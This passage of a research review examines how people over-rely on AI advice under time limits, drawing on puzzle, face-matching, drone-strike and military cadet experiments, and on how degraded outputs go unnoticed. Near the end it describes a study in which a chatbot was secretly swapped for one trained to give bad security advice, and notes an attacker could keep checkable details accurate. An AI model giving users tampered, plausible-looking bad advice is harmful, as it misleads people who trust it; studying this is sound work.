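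In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the AI's recommendation came with the puzzle and was wrong or inferior, they gave the same answer as the AI 51% of the time without timers and 56% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who had worked under timers kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared. The untimed blocks were therefore a poor comparison, since many of them came after a timed block.

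The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, recommendation first | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy, recommendation first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Accuracy, no AI | 66% | 51% |

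The rise from 41% to 59% was statistically significant, but Swaroop and colleagues describe the rise from 36% to 44% as marginal. In the group with a random mixture, overreliance was 50% without timers and 44% with them. The study's measure of overreliance also counts cases where people accepted an inferior medicine that would still have cured the alien, so it overstates how often they accepted advice that was simply wrong.

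When the recommendation came first, accuracy fell by only 3 points, although overreliance rose by 18. Participants who saw it first averaged 41 seconds per puzzle with timers and 76 without. With timers, they could therefore treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16. A hospital with a queue of patients might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for speed when treating minor complaints, but not when a wrong medicine could kill.

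Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendation acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust. A deadline can make them stop adjusting too soon. If this is right, a deadline should favour whatever the person had in mind first, which is their own answer if they give one before seeing the AI's advice.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time people had to look at a problem before giving a first answer, and separately the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People generally tended to keep their first answers, and they were usually less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to reconsider. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task.

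Asking people for their own answer first protects them from some of the AI's mistakes, but under a tight deadline it could also stop them from using the AI's help.

### People who over-rely more than others

Averages hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in their second experiment into two equal groups by how often they followed bad recommendations. Those who followed them more often in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without timers.

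With AI help, the group that over-relied less was more accurate than either the AI alone or people working without it, but the group that over-relied more was not. Sorting people by how often they accept bad advice almost guarantees a difference in accuracy, so Swaroop and colleagues also sorted them by their overreliance in the first half of the session, compared their accuracy in the second half, and found much the same result.

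The timing of the advice mattered most for people who over-relied on it. On hard puzzles under time pressure, they scored about 55% when the recommendation came first and about 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when the recommendation came first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it supports running another experiment more than it supports redesigning a workplace.

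Swaroop and colleagues found no personality measure that was a statistically significant predictor of overreliance. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who scored higher on a short questionnaire about trust in AI were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, while people who did better on a brief intelligence test were less likely to. In Study 2, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot, and there was no sign that the 30-second limit affected trusting people more than others. Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, however, so some may have reported more trust because they had just been relying on the chatbot.

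### Limits of a few seconds

Earlier experiments used simpler automated aids and much shorter tasks. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. According to a follow-up study, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller reported the same tendency to comply in a 2009 journal article.

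Their result shows why relying more on an aid under a deadline is not necessarily a mistake. People with little time and a good aid should follow it more often, because time pressure worsens their judgement but not the aid's. Relying on it more does harm if the aid becomes unreliable and they have no time to notice.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only the small part they uncovered with a mouse, so the computer could record how much of the bag they searched. On half of the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a weapon.

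People given 5 seconds detected weapons less well, and when a bag contained no weapon, they uncovered less of it before deciding. The aid did not offset this, and overall, people performed worse with it than without it, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability. This is clear evidence of reduced checking, but it does not by itself show that people accepted wrong advice, because someone who searches only half of a bag may still find the weapon.

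A more recent experiment used a task close to the work of a border officer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both faces belonged to the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. Hua and colleagues told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

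The system's advice improved accuracy at all three viewing times and helped most under greater time pressure. People with the advice were less accurate on average than the system alone. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy at every viewing time.

Advice can improve accuracy more under time pressure even if people are no readier to accept it. Suppose that people's first answers are wrong 20% of the time after a long look and 40% of the time after a short one, and that in both cases they switch to the right answer half the time when correct advice contradicts them. Correct advice then raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points after the long look and 20 after the short one, because hurried people make more mistakes that it can correct.

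Each participant also saw only two system errors at each viewing time. In one, the system wrongly matched photographs of two different people, and in the other, it wrongly judged two photographs of the same person to show different people. An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues used an easier face test and found effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The researchers thought the test had been too easy for time pressure to matter much.

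*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment with pathology images in which 28 people gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. On this kind of measure, 0 means that the person kept their own estimate and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. Because the average combines right and wrong advice, it does not show whether people accepted more mistakes under time pressure. It is unclear whether this experiment is separate from the one in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which also studied AI advice and time pressure in pathology.

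### Why the results differ

Overreliance rose most clearly with a 60-second timer that people could ignore. A firm 30-second limit produced no reliable change, so shorter limits have not consistently led to more overreliance.

| Experiment | Time available | AI accuracy | When advice came | Chance to check it | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds or unlimited | About 50% | When the person asked for it | Could rework the puzzle | No reliable change in following wrong advice |
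| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Recommended 60 seconds or no timer | 70%, with half credit for inferior answers | With the puzzle | Could apply the rules on screen | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| The same experiment | The same | The same | After a first answer | The same | Overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, a marginal change |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds | 85% | Before the image | Could search the image until time ran out | Less searching of bags without weapons |
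| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds of viewing | 92.3% | After a first answer | None, because the faces had gone | Advice raised accuracy more, but wrong advice lowered it at every viewing time |

How people obtain the advice may be part of the explanation. A recommendation already on the screen saves time, whereas consulting a chatbot takes time. People who open a chatbot have also already decided they want its help, and they followed wrong advice so often without a time limit that there was less room for a deadline to raise the rate.

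The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Hua and colleagues shortened the time for looking at the evidence, which left people with a weaker first answer to compare with the advice. Shortening the time for reconsidering instead leaves people little opportunity to change an answer they have already given.

When people can't check the advice at all, they may be most accurate if they always follow it. Hua and colleagues note that people usually get 20% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong. A participant who always agreed with the system would have been right 92.3% of the time, more often than the average participant, but would also have accepted all of its mistakes and so provided no safeguard against them.

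The effect of the AI's error rate is harder to isolate. Rice and colleagues varied reliability and time pressure together, and reliability determined whether extra dependence helped or harmed overall performance. Comparing the other experiments can't show how a lower error rate changes overreliance under a deadline, because they also differ in their tasks, their time limits and the order in which people saw the advice.

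People can also use automation more without accepting more of its mistakes. In a 2009 experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions using automated planning tools. Under time pressure, they used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Logs from a crisis could likewise record staff using an AI system more even though they were still thinking about its outputs.

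### From puzzles to professional work

Puzzle experiments are good at showing cause and effect because researchers know the right answer to every puzzle, decide when the AI will be wrong, and randomly assign people to a time limit. In a real office, the busiest days may also bring the hardest cases, and nobody may ever learn which outputs were wrong.

These rates cannot be applied directly to defence or public decision-making. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half the time and chose mistakes that many people find convincing. An organisation would not knowingly buy a system with that error rate for serious decisions, but staff who see mistakes less often may also be less prepared for them. The kinds of error would differ too. An experienced analyst might spot a label that makes no sense in its setting more easily than a student spots a tempting wrong answer to a riddle, but might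 miss an error caused by old data because nothing in the output looks wrong.

Participants solving a puzzle have all the information they need, so they can check the AI's answer by reasoning alone. But professionals often have to open another file, wait for a colleague or judge whether two sources conflict. Swaroop and colleagues note that prior knowledge matters in many real settings but not in their puzzles, and that the AI's explanations were unusually easy to verify.

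The deadlines in these experiments are also much shorter than many working deadlines. Most gave people between 2 and 60 seconds. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which used drone-operator scenarios, gave them 15 or 4 seconds. The analyst at 14:06 had four minutes and had to choose how to use them, but none of these experiments let people choose between a quick check and a better but slower one.

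Face matching is closer to an actual job, that of passport officers. Hua and colleagues cite passport control targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. They also note that experienced staff sometimes match faces no better than beginners, although highly trained facial examiners do better. Findings from volunteers may therefore apply quite well to some border staff. It is less clear that they apply to doctors or intelligence analysts, whose training gives them knowledge the volunteers lacked.

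Professionals also face more serious consequences, which should give them a stronger reason to check. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tested higher stakes without a time limit. Participants with more at stake took longer to decide, but they tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. The result on wrong advice was only a trend, but it suggests that people can spend extra time on a decision without using it to find the AI's mistakes.

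## How soldiers and cadets respond to AI advice

Most participants in the time-limit experiments were civilians. Soldiers train for decisions that can kill, which could make them quicker to spot bad advice or to act on it. Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels tested this with a simulated drone strike, varying the deadline and the difficulty of the decision separately.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* reports results from 36 cadets and officers who played drone operators. In each scenario, they had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. If they ran out of time, the next scenario began. In half the scenarios, an AI system recommended a decision after they had reviewed the details.

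Two panels of five officers helped build the scenarios, according to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on the drone task. The first panel, made up of experts, assessed 128 situations that varied in the importance of the target, the risk to civilians and buildings, the possible allied losses and the consequences of acting or holding fire. They judged 30 of these clear and 55 morally demanding. The second panel said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would.

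In the 15 clear attack scenarios, enemies were present and an attack put no civilians or infrastructure at risk. In the 15 clear no-attack scenarios, either no enemies were present or the likely harm outweighed the military gain. The 15 hard scenarios had no clear answer, because an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could lead to allied deaths.

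Participants attacked in 96% of the clear attack scenarios, 2% of the clear no-attack scenarios and 60% of the hard ones. The expert officers had chosen to attack 20% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the officers were helping to select scenarios while the participants played through 180 of them, but it shows how little agreement there was on the right answer.

### Wrong advice with 15 seconds or 4

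The conference paper reports that neither the time limit nor the AI's advice affected how often people attacked. People could still have relied too much on the AI. If an AI system sometimes wrongly recommends attacking and sometimes wrongly recommends holding fire, people who always follow it may attack about as often as people who ignore it.

*Split-Second Decisions* included some AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Higher time pressure did not increase this effect, and time pressure by itself did not significantly change participants' moral decisions. The preprint concludes that, in morally loaded situations, time pressure alone may not predict overreliance on AI.

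This is the most direct evidence on soldiers and deadlines, and it goes against what the researchers expected. But it is a null result from a small experiment, which could easily have missed a modest rise in overreliance. There were 36 participants and 15 decisions of each type for each combination of time limit and advice, and only some of those decisions could carry wrong advice. The test statistics in the conference paper also imply that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the 36 participants.

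The design may also have protected participants from overreliance. Four seconds may be enough to spot an obviously wrong recommendation, but not to find an error that takes some thought. Participants also saw the scenario before the recommendation, so they could start to form their own view. When Swaroop and colleagues tested civilians, a deadline clearly increased overreliance only when the recommendation appeared together with the problem.

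In other tasks, less time has made people worse at catching errors. The conference paper cites a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which participants used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions. They caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

### Feeling less responsible

The AI and the shorter time limit both made the Belgian participants feel less responsible. After each decision they saw a picture of its outcome, good or bad, and rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible). The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, and 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4 seconds. The fall under time pressure was somewhat larger in the hard scenarios, from 73.8 to 70.3.

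These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. They gave their ratings after seeing the outcome, so the ratings may partly reflect whether the strike went well.

The conference paper takes the lower responsibility ratings as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But someone can feel less responsible and still reject a bad recommendation. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants felt less responsible when they had AI support, especially under high time pressure, but they did not follow wrong advice more often as time pressure increased. They also appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave wrong advice, so they were not simply handing the decision over to it.

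A lower sense of responsibility could still lead to more errors over months of work, since the two were linked in Skitka's cockpit experiment. An operator who feels a little less responsible for each strike may put less effort into checking the hundredth one, and a single laboratory session would not reveal this.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues used a simpler task, in which every case had a right answer. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

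After five practice rounds without a time limit, each cadet classified ten aircraft. The cadet gave a first answer, usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed that answer. In some rounds, the cadet's team could not be reached and no advice came. Some cadets read that their adviser had been extensively tested and trained for the conditions, while others read that testing and training were still under way. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

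The civilians had done the same task in 2022, as part of a larger survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Both groups had 10 seconds per aircraft for the first five pictures and 7 seconds for the last five, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the shorter limit because the last five pictures also hid more of the aircraft. If people made more mistakes in these harder rounds, the cause could be the shorter time, the hidden parts or both. The main comparison excludes the harder rounds because a participant who can't see one of the features can't confirm that the advice is wrong.

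| AI advice on the easier pictures | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Wrong-advice decisions only, after statistical adjustment: followed it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first percentages understate overreliance because their denominator appears to include every decision with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 236 cadets made 1,180 decisions on the easier pictures, and about 44% of all decisions came with AI advice. Applying that share to the cadets' decisions gives roughly 519, close to the 516 in the table. If half of the 516 decisions came with wrong advice, cadets followed it in 20 of 258, or 7.8%. The same calculation gives 18.0% for civilians.

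Kahn and colleagues' adjusted figures are close to these because they also count only decisions where the advice was wrong. Their statistical model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The cadets' rate is roughly half the civilians' with either way of counting, but 8% is a better starting point than 4% for estimating how often a cadet will accept a wrong label.

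Even 8% underestimates how easily the AI could change a cadet's mind, because it includes decisions in which cadets had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. Cadets were probably right at first more often than civilians, so they had more opportunities to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people whose first answer was right, the gap between the groups may therefore be wider than the adjusted figures suggest.

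### Whether both groups rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues classify the 44% and 45% in the third row of the table as algorithm aversion. They conclude that it was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. The counts don't clearly support either conclusion.

The study defines following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept hers would therefore seem to count as having rejected the advice. If the AI's advice was correct in half of the 516 decisions, cadets supposedly rejected it in 229 of those 258, or 89%. Cadets who were right 77% of the time in practice are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably agreed with the AI from the start.

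A rough adjustment is possible. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, about 199 of the 229 needed no correction, and about 30 were true rejections. For civilians, who were right 52% of the time in practice, about 300 of the 718 would be true rejections. True rejections would then make up about 12% of the cadets' decisions where the advice was right and 38% of the civilians', so the cadets may have done much better despite the near-identical percentages.

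These estimates are uncertain because practice had no time limit and may have been easier or harder than the real rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Rejecting good advice may still have been more common than following bad advice, but for cadets the rough comparison is 30 against 20 rather than 229 against 20.

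### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and in AI makes cadets better at using AI systems, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets choose to apply and the academy selects among them, so they may have differed from other students before they arrived.

The most obvious difference is skill at the task. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, and the civilians got 52%. There were only two possible answers, so the average civilian did barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice, even without a psychological bias towards it.

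The cadets' advantage remains when the statistical model controls for practice scores. But those scores are based on only five pictures, so they are a crude measure of skill. Skill could also have two opposing effects on the result. A skilled person is more often right at first, and so has more chances to be misled, but is also more confident about overruling the adviser. These effects could cancel out and make practice scores look irrelevant.

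Based on the switching rates that Kahn and colleagues report, cadets changed their answers 46% less often than civilians after AI advice and 45% less often after advice from a human analyst. If lessons about AI were the main cause, the gap should have been larger for AI advice. These rates include right and wrong advice, so they do not measure overreliance, but they suggest that cadets were more attached to their own answers whoever disagreed with them. That could come from military training, better eyesight for wing tips or the self-confidence of people who get into West Point.

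The groups also answered three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. In that time, many people became familiar with chatbots and their confidently worded mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. Their first reason concerns how well people perform the task, but the experiment is about how they treat the advice. The civilians also came from nine countries, including China, Russia and Japan, while the cadets were all at one American academy.

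One result does fit the idea that military education teaches people what to ask about a system. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). The description made little difference to civilians (11.7% and 11.4%). In a real headquarters, a well-tested system should deserve more trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Cadets who respond to such claims will do well if the claims are true, but a supplier that exaggerates its testing could mislead them more easily than it could mislead civilians.

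To separate the effect of training from these differences, researchers would have to train a random selection of cadets and compare how well the trained and untrained groups tell right advice from wrong.

### A little knowledge of AI

Another possible explanation comes from the larger survey that included the 702 civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, sampling the general population in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and urban adults in China and Russia. They compared people's reliance on AI with their AI background, an index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

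People with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among people with a little background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If this is right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to accept a wrong label, while a thorough education would make her less likely to.

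Being at the upper end of the curve depends less on knowledge than the index's name suggests. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly, so knowledge counted for one-fifth of the index, and familiarity and experience for two-fifths each. A person could score quite highly by following news about AI, knowing some programming and recognising that a translation website uses AI. Such a person may be well prepared to judge an aircraft classifier, or may just have had more contact with computers. The survey also compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how learning more would affect any one person.

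West Point cadets scored higher on AI background than the matched civilians (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), and 14% of the cadets answered both knowledge questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts cadets at a level of AI background at which people judge AI advice better. In their model, however, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

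The West Point comparison therefore adds no independent evidence that AI knowledge protected the cadets. The curve could still be right, because the model tested only for a steady rise or fall. If overreliance first rises with knowledge and then falls, a straight line through the data can come out nearly flat.

### When the evidence stays on the screen

In a 2024 choice experiment, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy seemed to take almost no notice of AI labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports the experiment, which systematically varied several features of a situation to estimate how much each one affected the trainees' choices.

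Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger played by an actor approached or walked past the soldiers. They could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking, but the rules of engagement allowed this only if they positively identified hostile intent. The stranger had a gun in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had labels in the style of object-recognition software, some correct and some incorrect, and the rest had no labels.

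Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The team had told trainees beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Trainees could also see the stranger throughout. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they can see.

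In the first set of clips, trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. With other features at their average, the fitted model implies that they made the right decision about 93% of the time with the rifle but only about 29% of the time with the camera, even in the sharper footage, which means they usually fired at someone carrying a camera. A correct label could have improved these decisions considerably, but it did not noticeably do so.

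Trainees were right about 95% of the time on average in the second set of clips, which had sharper footage, so even perfect labels could hardly have improved their decisions. The labels' lack of effect in that set may mean only that trainees didn't need them, whereas in the first set it looks like under-reliance.

The experiment could also have been too small to detect a real effect of the labels, good or bad. The analysis split the 81 trainees' 972 decisions into four groups by clip series and picture quality. For the sharper clips in the second series, the results are compatible with correct labels doing anything from modestly lowering the odds of a right decision to tripling them.

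People respond very differently when the evidence disappears before they hear the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture had a symbol showing whether the place held enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol and decide whether to fire a missile.

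Before participants made their final choice, a robot gave its opinion. It told them that it was fallible and that the choice was theirs. It did not actually analyse the pictures, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Students with a robot in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
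| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with participants, it was usually wrong, because their first answers were usually right and there were only two possible answers. Participants still switched to the robot's answer most of the time. In the laboratory, those who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49% on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. People who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to switch.

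A humanlike appearance made little difference. Students responded similarly to a robot in the room and one projected on a screen, and online participants deferred to a machine that displayed its advice in a text box nearly as often (65.1%) as to an animated humanoid (67.9%). Participants in both experiments were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. People may therefore resist wrong AI advice to attack more than wrong advice to hold fire, at least if they take the simulated deaths seriously.

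None of these participants took part as soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Participants had unlimited time for the final decision but could not look at the symbol again, so more time gave them nothing new to check. The analyst at 14:06 is more like the Australian gunners as long as the raw video is available. If her only other source were a three-second glimpse of the trucks that morning, she would be more like Holbrook's students, and a later deadline would not help her much.

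### Choices and opinions

The Belgian, West Point and Australian studies recorded what military participants did in a simulated task. Holbrook and colleagues, and Horowitz and Kahn, did the same with civilians. But a field study with 62 American military cadets shows that recording behaviour is not enough to measure overreliance.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), the cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million deaths.

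The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. Robot and human advisers had almost the same influence (49% and 48%). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original answer.

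These cadets were open to influence, but neither recommendation was a mistake they should have caught, so the study can't show overreliance. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they considered the problem again. Tossell and colleagues did not test the effect of a deadline.

Other military studies measure only attitudes. Paul Lushenko's 2025 study of US officers, *AI, trust, and the war room*, was a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people judge invented options whose features vary at random. Researchers can then estimate which features raise or lower trust. Kahn and colleagues cite it alongside a 2024 study of American cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and summarise this work as showing that people in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate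 use and oversight of AI".

An army can use such surveys to learn whether its officers will welcome a system and what assurances they want first, but not to predict how they will act on its advice. In the West Point comparison, slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points. But across the full set of attitude questions, the two groups had nearly the same average trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, on a scale from 0 to 1), even though civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Nor did the trust score predict who would follow wrong advice.

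## How people notice, or miss, degraded outputs

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI made mistakes at a steady rate, but in real use a system can get worse. An output is degraded when it is less accurate than the system's usual standard. People used to that standard may keep relying on the system after its accuracy drops. They may notice a single wrong output without realising that the system has become less accurate overall, or sense a decline without being able to tell which outputs are wrong.

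### Four sources of degraded output

Outputs can degrade because data are stale or missing, the software has a fault, the system meets conditions it was not built for, or someone has tampered with it. The table shows how each cause could have produced the false rocket-launcher label in the invented case of the analyst at 14:06.

| Source | Example | What the analyst could see | What stays hidden |
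|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | The images are a day old | The date, if the screen shows it | What has changed since then |
| Software fault | An update has swapped two vehicle codes | An error message or an absurd label, if she is lucky | A wrong label that looks normal |
| Conditions the system was not built for | Snow covers the trucks, and the software learned from summer images | The snow | How far accuracy has fallen |
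| Tampering | An enemy has altered the vehicle library | A label that clashes with other evidence | The alteration, and which vehicles it affects |

These sources can overlap. For example, a software fault may cause missing data, and the output may not show that anything is missing. If a database query fails and returns zero, an official can't tell that zero from a real count of zero previous incidents.

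A user may see a change in conditions, such as snow, that the software doesn't account for, but the output may look as certain as before. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable medical system may predict a low risk of cancer with high confidence even when a case is unlike those it was trained on. A busy clinician may then stop considering other diagnoses.

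Tampering may be the hardest cause of degraded outputs to spot, because an attacker can choose errors that look sensible, while accidental errors are arbitrary and some will look absurd.

### When wrong advice reads like right advice

Older automation often failed visibly, with a blank screen or a needle stuck at zero, whereas a chatbot can write a wrong answer in the same clear prose as a right one. Standard report formats can also hide problems when software fills in every heading, because a person who lacked a fact might have left a gap or a question mark that warned the reader.

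Fluent AI help can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

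*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would notice that someone had tampered with a chatbot. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, were asked to set up a work laptop with help from a cybersecurity chatbot. Their five tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. The chatbot generally gave good advice on the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. They varied the task order, so different people got bad advice on different subjects.

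Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. (That would make at least 20 tasks, but Lit and colleagues count only 16 of 30 as completed using bad advice, perhaps because some people followed it without finishing.)

Many participants noticed something was wrong. Lit and colleagues classed them as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks with the good version and 11 of 28 with the bad one, excluding a few unrated tasks. Most of those who distrusted the bad version still followed at least one piece of bad advice. One participant reported having no experience with firewalls and "little confidence" in the instructions, but carried them out anyway. No participant reported suspecting the deception.

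Prior knowledge made a large difference to whether people rejected bad advice. Most rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock, because they could see the danger of leaving a computer unlocked. More accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but can cause problems.

People also judged the advice by the directions that came with it. In a pilot test, the chatbot sometimes said a Windows button was on the wrong side of the screen, and people trusted it less. The researchers corrected these errors for the main study. Some participants then took correct directions to a setting as a sign that the advice about the setting was correct too. An attacker could exploit this by keeping every checkable detail accurate.

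The study had no group working without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether some people would have chosen weak passwords anyway. The written tasks also told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and participants had no internet access to check it. The results therefore apply more to new staff with one official source of help than to people who can ask a colleague.

### Steady automation and silent failures

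Automated systems failed silently before chatbots existed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on such failures with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives details of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

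Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the centre of a window and managed the fuel of a simulated aircraft while automation monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

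For half the participants, the automation caught malfunctions at a constant rate, 14 of 16 for some and 9 of 16 for the others. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also asked them to focus on the other two tasks.

In the first ten minutes, people with variable automation and people with steady automation did about equally well. After that, those with variable automation caught significantly more of its failures in every ten-minute block. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for those with steady automation stayed low.

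The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment. People who had worked with steady automation were slow to adapt even to this complete breakdown. They caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other participants.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation whose behaviour varies would prevent such a view from forming.

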